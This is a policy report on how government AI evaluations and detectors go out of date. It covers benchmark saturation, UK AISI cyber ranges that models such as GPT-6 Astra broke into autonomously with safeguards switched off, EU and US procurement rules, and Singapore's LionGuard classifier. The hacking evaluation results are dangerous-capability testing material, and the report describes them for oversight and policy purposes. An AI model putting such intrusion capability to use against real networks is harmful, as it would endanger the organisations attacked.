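Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 widely used text benchmarks, which are public or semi-public evaluation suites, and rated 29 of them as highly saturated. They calculated an index from the best and fifth-best scores, s₁ and s₅:

S = exp(−((s₁ − s₅) / SE)²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two scores. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with random error, and a value of 0.7 or more counts as high. The index can be high even when the top scores are well below 100%. Akhtar and colleagues call it stagnation when the top scores are close together at a low level, and the scores of a better generation of models may later spread out again.

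The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the standard error was calculated. To stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating, the calculation treats each benchmark as if it had only the square root of its real number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 91% on a benchmark with 400 questions. Treating it as if it had 20 questions gives a standard error of 8 points and a high index of 0.78. Using all 400 gives a standard error of 1.8 points and a very low index of 0.007.

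When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, but only 18% stayed in the same category out of five. Most of the others moved to a neighboring category. The study is therefore better evidence of how benchmarks rank by saturation than of how many are saturated.

A benchmark's age and number of questions had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions reduce the standard error. The link with age is modest. 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. If the 43% figure is even roughly right, a test suite that takes an agency two years to deliver has a substantial risk of already being saturated by then.

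Keeping the questions private made no clear difference to how saturated a benchmark was, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, far too few to rule out a benefit. Even when secrecy reduces leakage, models can still get better at the task. Benchmarks put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, though the study can't show that the experts were the reason.

### AISI's first two networks

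AISI's researchers often have only a short time with a model before its release. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* gives this as one reason the institute chose automated tests early on. The institute commissioned its own hacking challenges before adapting public ones, which probably reduced the risk of leakage.

AISI's first two simulated networks were The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company, and Cooling Tower, which includes industrial control systems. AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to complete the 32 steps of The Last Ones. It published results for seven models on the two networks in February or March 2026.

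In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that a newer version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. Models completed The Last Ones within about two months of AISI publishing its earlier results, and Cooling Tower within about three. AISI had built both networks before it published those results, so each had gone uncompleted for longer than that.

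A test is still useful after a model first beats it. By the formula above, a test gives the most information when a model succeeds about half the time, so The Last Ones was most informative about Mythos Preview just after the model first beat it. It was also useful before then, because AISI counts the steps a model completes. In April, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

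The network remains useful for testing weaker models. AISI has also used it to compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July, AISI estimated that recent open-weight models were about as good at hacking as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. The network could therefore help officials judge open-weight models for roughly four to seven months after it becomes too easy for the best closed ones.

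Models' scores had less room to rise on AISI's suite of shorter hacking tasks. The longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. By May, Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model processes. Without this limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. The limit keeps new results comparable with old ones, but the results understate what an attacker using more tokens could do.

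Developers also cannot easily predict how much harder to make the next suite. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. A developer who made the tasks four times longer would have expected 16 more months of use at the first rate but only about nine at the second.

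### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that undefended networks would soon be too easy to reveal differences between the most capable models. It then built a series of harder ones. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately leave a path for an attacker. The security company SpecterOps helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

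AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the results as a rapid advance since April. Constantin reports the figures below.

| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

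AISI published the results on 1 December, only 18 days after it finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra. If AISI started work on the Zero Energy network after its April report, it can't have finished before early September, and a model had beaten the network by 13 November. The network would then have been useful as a pass-or-fail test of the best models for at most about ten weeks after completion. It may have been out of date as soon as it was finished, since GPT-6 Astra existed in September and might have been able to beat it then.

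AISI's security problems may have taken up some of those weeks. After the incident it disclosed in August, the institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests while it tightened controls on internet access and set up live monitoring. It resumed most testing around 1 October. An agency that tests dangerous abilities has to spend time keeping its test environment secure as well as up to date.

Zero Energy was too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy for both Astra models, so none of the three had a success rate in the informative middle range. One Astra model succeeded in all 11 of its runs and the other in all 12, but these results don't show which is more reliable, because even a model with 12 successes in 12 runs could have a true success rate as low as about 78%. GPT-6.2 Astra did typically need only a little over a third of the time and about 40% of the money that the other Astra model needed,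 which is a clear difference. AISI could keep the network useful for longer by measuring how much time and money models need to succeed.

A suite with many tasks gives a better idea of how much models have improved. The testing company Irregular, working with OpenAI, ran the same two generations of models on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 challenges grouped by predicted difficulty. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%) and GPT-6 Astra solved 86 (38%). GPT-6 Astra's score leaves plenty of room to measure the next few models.

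AISI's results also apply only when conditions are fairly favorable to the attacker. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no security team, human or AI, responded to the attacks. Some of Windows' built-in defenses were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

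The error made the test easier than AISI intended. If all three models had the same extra access, the error doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't. If AISI corrects the error, it will need to retest at least one of the Astra models before comparing them with later models.

### The European Commission's tender

The European Commission's AI Office is paying outside contractors to develop many of its tests. The EU's AI Act allows the office to evaluate general-purpose AI models and the Commission to ask companies to reduce risks or restrict a model's availability, according to the Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*.

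The tender is worth €9,080,000, according to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six lots each cover a particular risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; loss of control over AI; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks.

The Commission had opened the tender by 2 May 2025 (MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025)). Nine months later, on 3 February 2026, SecureBio (2026) announced that it belonged to a consortium that had won the first lot, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The research organization FAR.AI leads the consortium, which has promised threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading AI models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Both announcements cover only the first lot, so they don't show how quickly the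 Commission awarded the others.

The nine-month selection need not make the tests out of date. AuftragSelect's listing of the tender, *artificial intelligence act*, describes workshops that produce risk scenarios and thresholds to guide the evaluations. The contractors also develop new tools that are private to the Commission. They do this work after the award, so they can take account of the latest models.

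The Commission had to choose the list of risks before the tender opened, but the categories are broad enough to last. Tests of a fixed difficulty can go out of date sooner. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking challenges before April 2025, but Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time a year later. If the Commission had fixed the difficulty of its hacking tests when it opened the tender, they could have been far too easy by the time a contractor delivered them. Models' knowledge of biology or chemistry may improve at a different rate, so the hacking figures can't show how long the first lot's tests will stay informative.

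Suppose a contractor needs five months to build a test, as AISI did for Zero Energy. A test under the first lot would then be ready around July 2026, 14 months after the tender opened. If models quickly saturated it, the contractor could build a replacement in another five months, provided the contract covered one. A replacement under a new tender would take about 14 months. SecureBio had already won a US government contract for similar evaluations, and a contractor with that experience might work faster.

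### When a saturated test has done its job

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation desirable when a valid benchmark measures a clearly defined ability, because it then shows that models have mastered the task. For a dangerous ability, an official may only need to know whether any model has crossed a threshold. If the official wants to know whether AI can break into a defended network, for example, it doesn't matter much that the test can't rank the models that succeed.

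Zero Energy partly did this job. AISI said its results supported OpenAI's judgment that both Astra models met the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability, and the NCSC told organizations to reassess their resilience. But OpenAI had already given GPT-6.2 Astra that rating when it launched the model about two weeks earlier, so AISI's report independently supported an existing decision.

This defense of saturated tests works only if a pass is good evidence of the danger. Success on The Last Ones did not show whether a model could attack a well-defended company. Zero Energy is stronger evidence, although a real company's security team might have noticed and stopped the attacks. Officials should also choose the threshold in advance and decide what they will do when a model crosses it. Otherwise, they may respond to a pass by asking for a harder test. The European tender pays for thresholds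 as well as tests, which is an advantage.

A pass is also more conclusive than a failure. The Astra models' 23 successes prove that they could break into that network under those conditions, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures don't prove that it couldn't, because a bigger budget, better supporting software or a human guide might have changed the result. An official therefore needs much more evidence to declare a model safe than to raise an alarm.

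Once a model has crossed the threshold, officials need to know whether its safeguards work, and the old test can help with that. A tester could run GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy again with the safeguards switched on. If it succeeded in only one of 12 runs, compared with all 12 without safeguards, that would be strong evidence that the safeguards had an effect. A test that the model usually failed even without safeguards would show this much less clearly.

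Saturation is much less reassuring in a test of good behavior. If a model refuses all 500 harmful requests in an evaluation suite, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, or 600 failures per 100,000 such requests. A model that fails once per 100,000 requests would almost always get the same perfect score, so the suite can't distinguish a fairly safe model from a very safe one. Agencies would need many more requests to tell them apart, including new kinds that people have devised to get around safeguards since the suite was frozen.

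## Contracts and grants that pay for updates

A vendor that has delivered a detector and collected its full fee has little financial reason to keep retraining it. An agency can change that by changing how it pays. Some contracts shorten the delivery lag, L, by bringing the first version sooner, and others shorten the refresh interval, R. In the earlier three-year example, regular updates added five times as many useful months as an 18-month cut in the lag. In April 2026, GAO considered it too soon to tell which approaches to buying AI would work best, so the case for each rests on reasoning and a few examples.

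### Subscriptions instead of copies

An agency that buys a copy of a detector gets one version, and R is the time until it buys the next. If it subscribes to an online service instead, the vendor can update every customer on the same day. The agency starts with the vendor's current version, and R then depends on the vendor's release schedule. Officials who manage some of the most sophisticated AI in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms. That fits the good results of the best maintained commercial tools in Purdue's test.

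If an agency subscribes to a detector that it uses for only part of the year, a fixed fee for updates plus a charge per file would probably work better than paying only by use. GSA chose to pay by use for its USAi platform because it expected most staff to use it only occasionally. The same arrangement would be cheap for an election office that needs a detector for three months a year, but the vendor would earn little in the other months, when it should be collecting new fakes.

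Subscriptions can be hard to leave. An online service stops working when the agency stops paying, unlike an old copy of a program. Staff also get used to one vendor's scores and build their procedures around them. A senior GSA official compared today's AI market to the search engine market of the early 2000s and warned agencies against committing to the next AltaVista or Ask Jeeves. An agency can protect itself by owning its labeled files and test records and making sure it can export them in a common format.

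Automatic updates can also make earlier tests misleading. The invented detector described at the start had 80% recall and a 10% false alarm rate at a threshold of 60. If an update raises every score by 20 points, the AUC stays the same, but recall at that threshold rises to 92% and the false alarm rate to 30%. Staff who rely on the old test would trust the flags far too much. The agency needs a version number on every result, notice of each change, and access to the old version until the agency has tested the new one.

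### Trials, modules and approved suppliers

An agency can pay several vendors for small trials before it commits to one. GAO found that Maven, the Pentagon's target-finding program, did this, and that GSA was testing the reliability of several AI products before awarding multi-year USAi contracts. A trial needn't increase L, because vendors can keep updating their tools while it runs. The agency can also see how quickly each vendor responds to a new generator, which it can't learn from a one-day demonstration. Suppose an agency pays three vendors $100,000 each for a three-month trial and then keeps one. It spends $200,000 on tools it won't keep and waits three months longer, but it learns something about R before it signs a large contract. Vendors will probably try harder during the trial than afterwards, so the contract should still include later tests.

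A modular contract divides a system into parts the agency can buy and replace separately. For example, one company could supply the software that stores suspicious files, another could collect new fakes, and a third could supply the detector. When the detector goes out of date, the agency replaces only that part. This shortens R but may lengthen L for the first version, since someone has to plan how the parts will connect. It can also be unclear who is responsible for a failure. If the storage software compresses a fake video and the detector then misses it, each company can blame the other.

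Standing lists of approved suppliers mainly shorten L. GSA's Multiple Award Schedule is a catalog of pre-approved vendors with set prices, and the Pentagon has agreements with several vendors through a program called Tradewinds. For smaller defense purchases, GAO's medians imply that an order saves about ten weeks compared with a new contract. An agency could also place a new order every six months for whichever detector on the list does best. It would need to get security approval for two or three detectors in advance, because a seven-month review after each order would cancel out the benefit.

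The list can also go out of date if a company that joined in 2024 still sells its old product while a better newcomer waits for approval. Contract terms can also cause problems. Because FEMA placed a quick order through an existing contract, it could not require testing after the award. GSA, however, can change the terms of many schedule contracts at once. It planned to add its new AI clause to the schedule on 6 November 2026, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, from the law firm Wiley.

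### Other transaction agreements and the Hive contract

Other transaction agreements let the agency and the vendor negotiate terms that federal acquisition regulations would normally set. GAO reports that they can ease vendors' concerns about award times, intellectual property and the special accounting systems that government contracts can require. This can shorten L and attract companies that don't usually sell to the government. The agreement can also require monthly retraining, but it doesn't do so by default.

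The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced an award for deepfake detection on 5 December 2024. According to Perez in *Pentagon to Prototype Deepfake Detection Tech*, the company Hive would develop a prototype over two years for $2.4 million. DIU usually pays for prototypes through other transaction agreements, though news reports call this award a contract. DIU wanted detection that could keep pace with new deepfake generators, which is the right aim, but Perez mentions no minimum recall or schedule for updates.

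Hive said it would support the intelligence community with detectors for video, images and sound, installed offline on the customer's premises. This keeps secret files away from Hive's servers and prevents silent updates. But someone has to bring in and install each new version, so R could be much longer than for Hive's online customers. Hive also can't see which fakes its detector misses unless officials share them.

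If work began when DIU announced the award, the two years end in December 2026. The announcements came at the start, so they can't show whether the detector kept up with new fakes. That would require measuring its recall on new fakes at several dates. In Purdue's 2025 test, Hive's commercial detector did well on images but missed most of the fake videos. The military version may have been better or worse.

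A quick award doesn't always lead to quick use across an organization. The Defense Innovation Unit's *Commercial Solutions Deliver Digital Signature Management Platforms and Services* (2024) describes a project to protect defense staff's personal data. The unit launched the project in late 2022 and in November 2024 issued memos confirming that the prototypes had succeeded. US law allows a successful prototype to lead to a production contract without another competition if vendors competed for the prototype. That can save months, but a detector that wins the first competition may no longer be the best one two years later.

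GAO warns that other transaction agreements may provide less accountability and transparency than ordinary contracts. This matters more for a detector than for most software, because an outsider who doesn't know the required recall or the test results can't tell whether the tool is out of date.

### What OMB requires

The main US government rules for buying AI are in *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the director of OMB. It applies to contracts from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025. It also applies when an agency uses an option to extend an older contract after that date, which gives officials a chance to improve the terms.

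Contracts must let agencies evaluate an AI system regularly, for example every quarter or twice a year, and vendors must provide enough access and time for this. Agencies can let the vendor do the testing, but they must monitor it closely and, if practicable, get results detailed enough for someone else to check. A contract can't stop officials from sharing test results within the agency, but the memorandum doesn't give the public a similar right to see them.

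The duty to repair a tool is much weaker. Vought encourages agencies to make vendors correct unacceptable performance, test new versions before installing them, and return to an old version if the new one fails. The memorandum also encourages agencies to link payment to performance. A contract can therefore comply with the memorandum if it gives an agency the right to find out that its detector is out of date but doesn't require the vendor to do anything about it.

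Contracts must permanently ban vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. This rule protects sensitive files, but it could hinder retraining, because the suspicious videos an agency receives are often the best examples of what its detector should catch. Officials can solve this by agreeing in the contract to release certain files for retraining, after removing anything private.

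The memorandum doesn't apply to the intelligence community or to AI that forms part of a national security system. It also excludes most research and work on AI tests meant for the public or the government as a whole. An agency usually has to follow the memorandum when it buys a detector for its own staff, but may not have to when it pays for a general evaluation suite.

### GSA's AI clause and the objections to it

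GSA has written a standard clause with more specific deadlines. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities in general. The final version, which took effect on 19 October 2026, is narrower. According to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it applies when an agency buys a product in which a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a material feature and handles government data. The clause would probably cover a content classifier built on a chatbot's model, but it seems to exclude a deepfake detector built on another kind of network.

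For products it does cover, the clause addresses several obstacles to updating. The contractor must report a material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards within seven calendar days, and the government can suspend use at any time (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Officials can also run automated tests on the system that staff use, rather than on a demonstration version. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the seven days start when the contractor identifies the change. The agency may therefore hear about it only after staff have begun using the new version, and a contractor that never looks for a decline may have nothing to report.

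The clause also gives agencies time to test a replacement model. Before withdrawing the old model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to provide access to both at once, for at least 30 days for a major new version and 15 days for a minor one. The March 2026 draft strictly required this overlap, according to the consultancy Winvale. GSA had softened the requirement to "reasonable efforts" by June, when the law firm PilieroMazza called it far less burdensome.

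Thirty days may be enough to run an evaluation suite, but a security authorization takes 210 days on average. Reviews of updates may be quicker, but an agency that needed a full authorization would have to stop using the tool for months or keep paying for the old model, if the vendor still offered it.

Contractors objected that they can't control models they don't own. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement noted in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that most contractors use or integrate other companies' models. It asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a model provider refuses to cooperate. Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, asked GSA to withdraw the rule entirely (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

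The final clause reflects part of this argument. It requires the contractor to tell the agency within five business days of learning that another company will retire a model, and to make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as possible. Zava gives a recent example of how much notice an agency might get. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November, 61 days later. An agency that used the model through a contractor could have heard as late as 7 October, with 54 days left. OpenAI also planned to shut down its Evals testing service on 30 November, so an agency that ran its tests there would have had to move them too.

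This seems a reasonable limit on the contractor's liability, but it leaves the agency with the problem. An agency that relies heavily on one model should ask how much notice the provider must give the contractor before it signs. It might also choose an open-weight model, which another company can retrain if the first loses interest. Nvidia argued that the June draft would have excluded such models, because their publishers may have no relationship with the government and couldn't meet its requirements. The final clause requires subcontractors to follow its rules only if they handle government data.

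GovWin's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* warned that, under the March draft, small companies using a frequently updated commercial platform might struggle to keep up with notices of changes. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, asked for a phased introduction and less compliance work. If the paperwork drives away small vendors, the agency may have fewer detectors to choose from, so it makes sense to ask for notices only of changes that could affect results.

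Some advocates worry about the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, says in *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) that the phrase could mean very different things to different people. A right to test is much less open to abuse if the agency has to publish its standard before it sees the results.

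### A sample update duty

Neither M-25-22 nor GSA's clause sets a minimum recall, because the right number depends on the tool. An agency that buys a deepfake detector could write its own terms, such as these:

- Every three months, the agency tests the version its staff use on 400 fakes from generators released or substantially changed since the last test, 200 fakes from older generators and 1,000 real files. The vendor does not see the files beforehand.
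- At the threshold staff use, the detector must catch at least 75% of the new fakes and 75% of the old ones, and wrongly flag no more than 10% of the real files.
- If it fails, the vendor has 45 days to install a version that passes on new files collected in the same way. The agency pays half the usual fee until then.
- If the vendor misses that deadline, or the detector fails two quarterly tests within 12 months, the agency can leave without penalty and take its labeled files and test records with it.

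The older fakes discourage the vendor from retraining only on new material. The number of new fakes also matters, because a detector whose true recall is 70% would reach 75% by luck about one time in six with 100 new fakes, but less than 2% of the time with 400.

In the worst case, a new generator comes out the day after a test. The agency finds the problem three months later and the vendor takes 45 days to fix it, so staff could miss the generator's fakes for four and a half months. The agency's security review also has to fit within the 45 days, since no sensible vendor would accept a penalty for a delay the agency caused.

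Even with these terms, a vendor could meet the duty without keeping the detector useful:

| Weakness | How a vendor could exploit it | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The minimum is an average | Catch 90% of fakes from six generators and 30% from two others, which averages 75% if each supplies 50 | Add a minimum of 60% for each generator |
| Test files pass through the vendor's servers | Recognize the test and have people check the files | Mix test files with ordinary ones, or test offline |
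| The vendor can predict the date | Use a slower, more expensive model during the test | Test on unannounced days |
| "Substantially changed" is vague | Argue that a difficult new generator is a minor update | Let the agency or an outside tester decide |
| One failure a year is allowed | Skip an update, accept half pay for 45 days and save the cost of retraining | Make the reduction larger than the saving |

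The minimum for each generator has to be well below 75%, because with only 50 fakes a good detector could easily score several points too low by chance. After a test, the agency could also give the vendor the fakes its detector missed. This would help the vendor retrain the detector, and would do little harm to the next test if the agency collected entirely new files for it.

Payment by results has drawbacks. Someone has to find and label at least 1,600 new fakes a year. Vendors will charge more if they might lose half their fee, and some may not bid at all. Vought also tells agencies to check that their measures match what they want to achieve. An office that mostly receives cloned voices, for example, would waste money by rewarding a vendor for catching face swaps.

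A contract for an evaluation suite needs to give the contractor a different duty, because the agency wants to know when the test has become too easy. It could require the contractor to add harder tasks within 90 days of any model passing 80% of the existing ones. AISI took five months to build its hardest network, so a contractor would need to keep some new tasks in reserve to meet this deadline.

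### Grants after the first version

Grants can include similar duties, but simply making each grant shorter would work less well. The US National Science Foundation usually takes about seven months to review an application and make an award. A team that had to compete for a new grant every year would need to apply five months into the current one. Researchers would spend much of their time on applications, and few good engineers would take a job that might end in a few months. A three-year award with a short review each year would avoid most of these problems. To get the next year's money, the team would have to test its detector on recent generators and publish the results, including the bad ones.

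Recurring challenges are better for finding good detectors than for maintaining them. A company can win one without having a product that an agency can use. PeakMetrics and Reality Defender (2025), for instance, won a joint US-Japanese defense challenge with a system that included deepfake detection. Selection can also be slow. In a Defense Innovation Unit (2025) contest for low-cost sensors that detect drones, more than six months passed between the launch in May 2025 and the announcement of the winner. Drone sensors are hardware, so a contest for detection software could be much faster.

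A sponsor could hold back part of the prize to pay for updates. From a prize of $500,000, the top award in the drone contest, it could pay the winner $300,000 at once and $50,000 in each of the next four quarters if the detector passed a test on new fakes. R would then be three months for the first year. The sponsor would still need to find a user and another source of money before the year ended.

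The most direct solution is to reserve money for maintenance when awarding the grant. For example, out of $1.2 million, an agency could spend $1 million on three years of research and keep $200,000 for updates over the following two years. At $50,000 per update, that would pay for a new version every six months. It would also leave a sixth less money for research, and some of the reserve would go to maintaining detectors that nobody wanted. The agency should therefore release the reserve only if an office has agreed to use the tool or there is good evidence that others already do.

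Under US law, an agency can use a grant to support free software that newsrooms, researchers and local governments all use, but it generally needs a procurement contract for updates that mainly serve its own staff. An agency that expects to be the main user should start planning the contract well before the research ends.

### What slower competition protects

Most of these arrangements are meant to save time, but some time-consuming steps also protect the public. GAO found that agency-directed purchases let an agency plan carefully and write terms that fit the tool and the people it will affect, though they can also slow the adoption of AI. Maven's early contracts were faster but lacked the requirements that officials needed to hold vendors to their promises.

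Open competition also lets people outside the agency find mistakes. Rivals can challenge an unfair award, as the satellite terminal company did. Under M-25-22, a solicitation must disclose, when practicable, whether the agency plans to use AI as the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. A detector's false alarm can get a genuine political video deleted or an innocent person accused, so the public has a strong interest in knowing how officials chose the tool and how often it is wrong.

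Avoiding a new competition may also save less time than it appears to. In the earlier estimates, using a new contract instead of an order added only two months to the delivery lag, far less than security authorization did. For a tool an agency expects to use for several years, it seems better to hold a proper competition once, for a contract that requires updates, and to speed up the security review.

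An agency with an election in four months doesn't have that choice. It could get a detector quickly through an order or an "other transaction" agreement, limited to six months with no automatic extension. It could also publish the contract's minimum recall and false alarm limit, along with the test results after the vote. Rival vendors and the public would then have some evidence for judging the tool when the agency opens a longer contract to competition.

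## Standing teams, continuous public tests and outside auditors

GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, can retrain its content classifier in under two minutes without asking a vendor. When a permanent team builds a tool, the people who notice it failing can also have the model, data and budget to fix it. Governments can also avoid repeated purchases by running public tests that stay open, paying outsiders for new fakes, or relying on private auditors, but someone still has to update the tool when a test or audit finds a problem.

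### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) builds many of its own evaluation suites. When one gets too easy, staff can start on a harder one straight away, whereas the European Commission needed nine months to choose a contractor. *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, an AISI job advertisement from summer 2026, describes a team that continuously builds more realistic networks and hacking challenges. A standing team doesn't guarantee an up-to-date test, since AISI's hardest network took five months to build and models beat it within weeks.

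Taxpayers pay for this work. AISI reports funding of £66 million a year and has more than 100 technical staff, so it receives less than £660,000 for each of them, including computing, grants and other employees' salaries. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. An office that needs one video detector couldn't justify spending on this scale, but the cost seems reasonable for tests that the whole government relies on. AISI's parent department, DSIT (2026), reported in July that the institute had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models.

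Ordinary hiring rules could easily have prevented AISI from recruiting such a team. AI specialists are used to starting a job about a week after they apply, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). Civil service jobs normally require fair and open competition, but the law lets the Commission make exceptions. It first let AISI appoint a few people to agreed types of role after technical and behavioral interviews. It monitored whether AISI kept to the conditions, then raised the limit, and has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations.

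These appointments are for fixed periods, so AISI may have to keep replacing people. For example, the Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists a head of testing approved for 24 months from April 2025. If all 100 technical staff had two-year appointments and left when they ended, AISI would need to recruit about one person a week to stay the same size.

AISI also pays more than the usual civil service scale. Most offers for the advertised job were between £65,000 and £145,000. At the highest level, £74,605 is base salary and £70,395 is a "technical allowance". The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, by comparison, had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026. Such vacancies limit what a permanent team can do, though differences in pay may not explain them.

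### Access that another government can interrupt

AISI's biggest weakness is that it can't make companies hand over their models. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI so that it could first make sure US systems were secure (Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

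The US government then reversed its decision, The Straits Times reported on 12 October (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). AISI had been without access for 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026).

A gap of 17 days does little harm by itself, and AISI can still test a model after its public release. But by then anyone can use the model, and a warning comes too late to affect the release. AISI also switched off models' safeguards when it tested them on its hardest network, and it might be unable to do that without the company's help. A long interruption could therefore make AISI's results later and less informative, even if its tests were up to date.

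The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, wants a UK regulator with the power to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported that the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system in August but did not rule out a law. A law would give companies a stronger reason to resist a request like the White House's. But they might release their models later in Britain, or not at all, so legal powers would not completely solve the problem.

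CAISI, AISI's US counterpart, also relies on voluntary agreements. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 model assessments and had just added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026).

AISI's software is less vulnerable to a dispute between governments. AISI publishes Inspect, a program for running evaluations that anyone can use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the US. An improvement to Inspect can therefore help all of them without another purchase. But Inspect only runs the tests, so someone still has to write harder ones. If most evaluators come to use the same software, a fault in it could affect all their results.

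### LionGuard, a classifier with successive versions

GovTech's classifier, LionGuard, checks what people type into a government chatbot and what the chatbot answers. GovTech built it because standard content classifiers often misunderstand Singlish, which mixes English with words from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. *LionGuard* (Foo and Khoo, 2024) reports that the classifier's first version beat widely used commercial services by 14% on Singlish when it only had to label text as safe or unsafe.

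The second version is quick to retrain because most of it stays fixed. An OpenAI model turns each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represent its meaning. A much smaller network, trained by GovTech, turns those numbers into scores for six kinds of harm and an overall verdict. Tan, Chua and colleagues (*LionGuard 2*, 2025) trained an early version of this network in about a minute on an ordinary processor. Adapting a large open model, LlamaGuard 3, took them 16 hours on a specialized chip. The two gave similar results on the team's own test, though the adapted LlamaGuard 3 scored four points higher on a public Singlish test.

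They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are right:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a classifier catches 80% of unsafe messages and 60% of its flags are right, its F1 is 69%.

| Version | Date | Change or result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LionGuard 1 | July 2024 | 14% better than commercial services on Singlish |
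| Updates to version 1 | September 2024 | New model files and thresholds, then a partial return to the old model |
| LionGuard 2 | July 2025 | F1 of 88.1% on a Singlish test, compared with 58.4% for version 1.1 |

According to the change log in GovTech's *lionguard-v1* (2024), the team changed the model files on 1 September and restored the model for safe-or-unsafe verdicts on 18 September. An agency that depends on a vendor may not be able to undo an update that quickly. GovTech has also published versions 2.1 and 2-lite.

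The 30-point gain doesn't show that version 1.1 had gone out of date. LionGuard 2 uses the same categories of harm as the Singlish test, whereas the first version used broader ones. Some of the same people built both LionGuard 2 and the test. To measure how much version 1.1 had declined, GovTech would have to run it on comparable texts from 2024 and 2025. F1 on the Tamil version of the test fell with the update, from 69.1% to 66.6%.

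The training data mattered more than the computing. With the same network design, training on comments from Singapore alone gave an average F1 of 80.3%, while training on public English datasets alone gave 45.3%. Combining them gave 81.5%. Retraining every week on generic data would therefore be much less useful than finding a few thousand new local examples. GovTech's public demonstration page, *LionGuard*, helps with this by recording anonymized inputs to improve the models.

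A tool that retrains in two minutes can still go a year between main versions, because someone has to find texts, label them and test the result. For LionGuard 2, the team compared labels from six AI models with labels from six people, then used the three models that best matched the people to label the whole dataset. This made labeling cheaper, but it could also pass on mistakes that the three models share.

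New versions are simple to distribute. GovTech offers LionGuard to government systems as an online service, according to Thian in *GovTech Singapore launches upgraded content guardrails for LLMs*, so agencies don't each have to buy the update. Tan and colleagues also planned to monitor performance continuously and retrain as needs change, but this was a plan, not a measured result.

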